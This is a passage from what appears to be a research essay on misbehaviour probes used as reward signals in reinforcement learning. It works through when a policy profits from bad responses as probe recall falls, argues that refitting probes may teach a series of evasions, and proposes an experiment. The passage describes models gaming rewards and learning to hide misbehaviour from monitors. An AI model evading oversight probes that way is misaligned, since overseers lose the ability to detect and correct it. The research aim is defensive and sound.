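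With the rewards from the earlier example (one extra point for a bad response, 1.5 points lost per flag and a 1% false positive rate), a bad response again earns more on average than a good one once recall drops below 0.68. Refits would have to come before that point, and each would need a new threshold as well as new weights. If they come later, training alternates between rewarding and penalising the bad behaviour, which might teach the policy a series of different evasions.

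No published experiment seems to have repeatedly refitted a misbehaviour probe during reinforcement learning while using the probe's output in the reward. Wong and colleagues came close when they fitted a probe on hacks from earlier runs, but they kept it fixed during the next runs. A small open model would be enough for a first test. The test would have to compare static and refitted probes at the same false positive rate, use a separate judge to check whether the misbehaviour had stopped, and fit fresh probes of several kinds at the end.

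Until somebody runs that test, a developer can refit a probe regularly and keep the new versions out of the reward. Nanda's concern applies when the refitted probes influence training, directly or through the choice of which model to release. A probe refitted only for auditing keeps up with changes in the model without giving the policy anything to optimise against, but refitting it still requires examples of whatever the policy has learned to hide.
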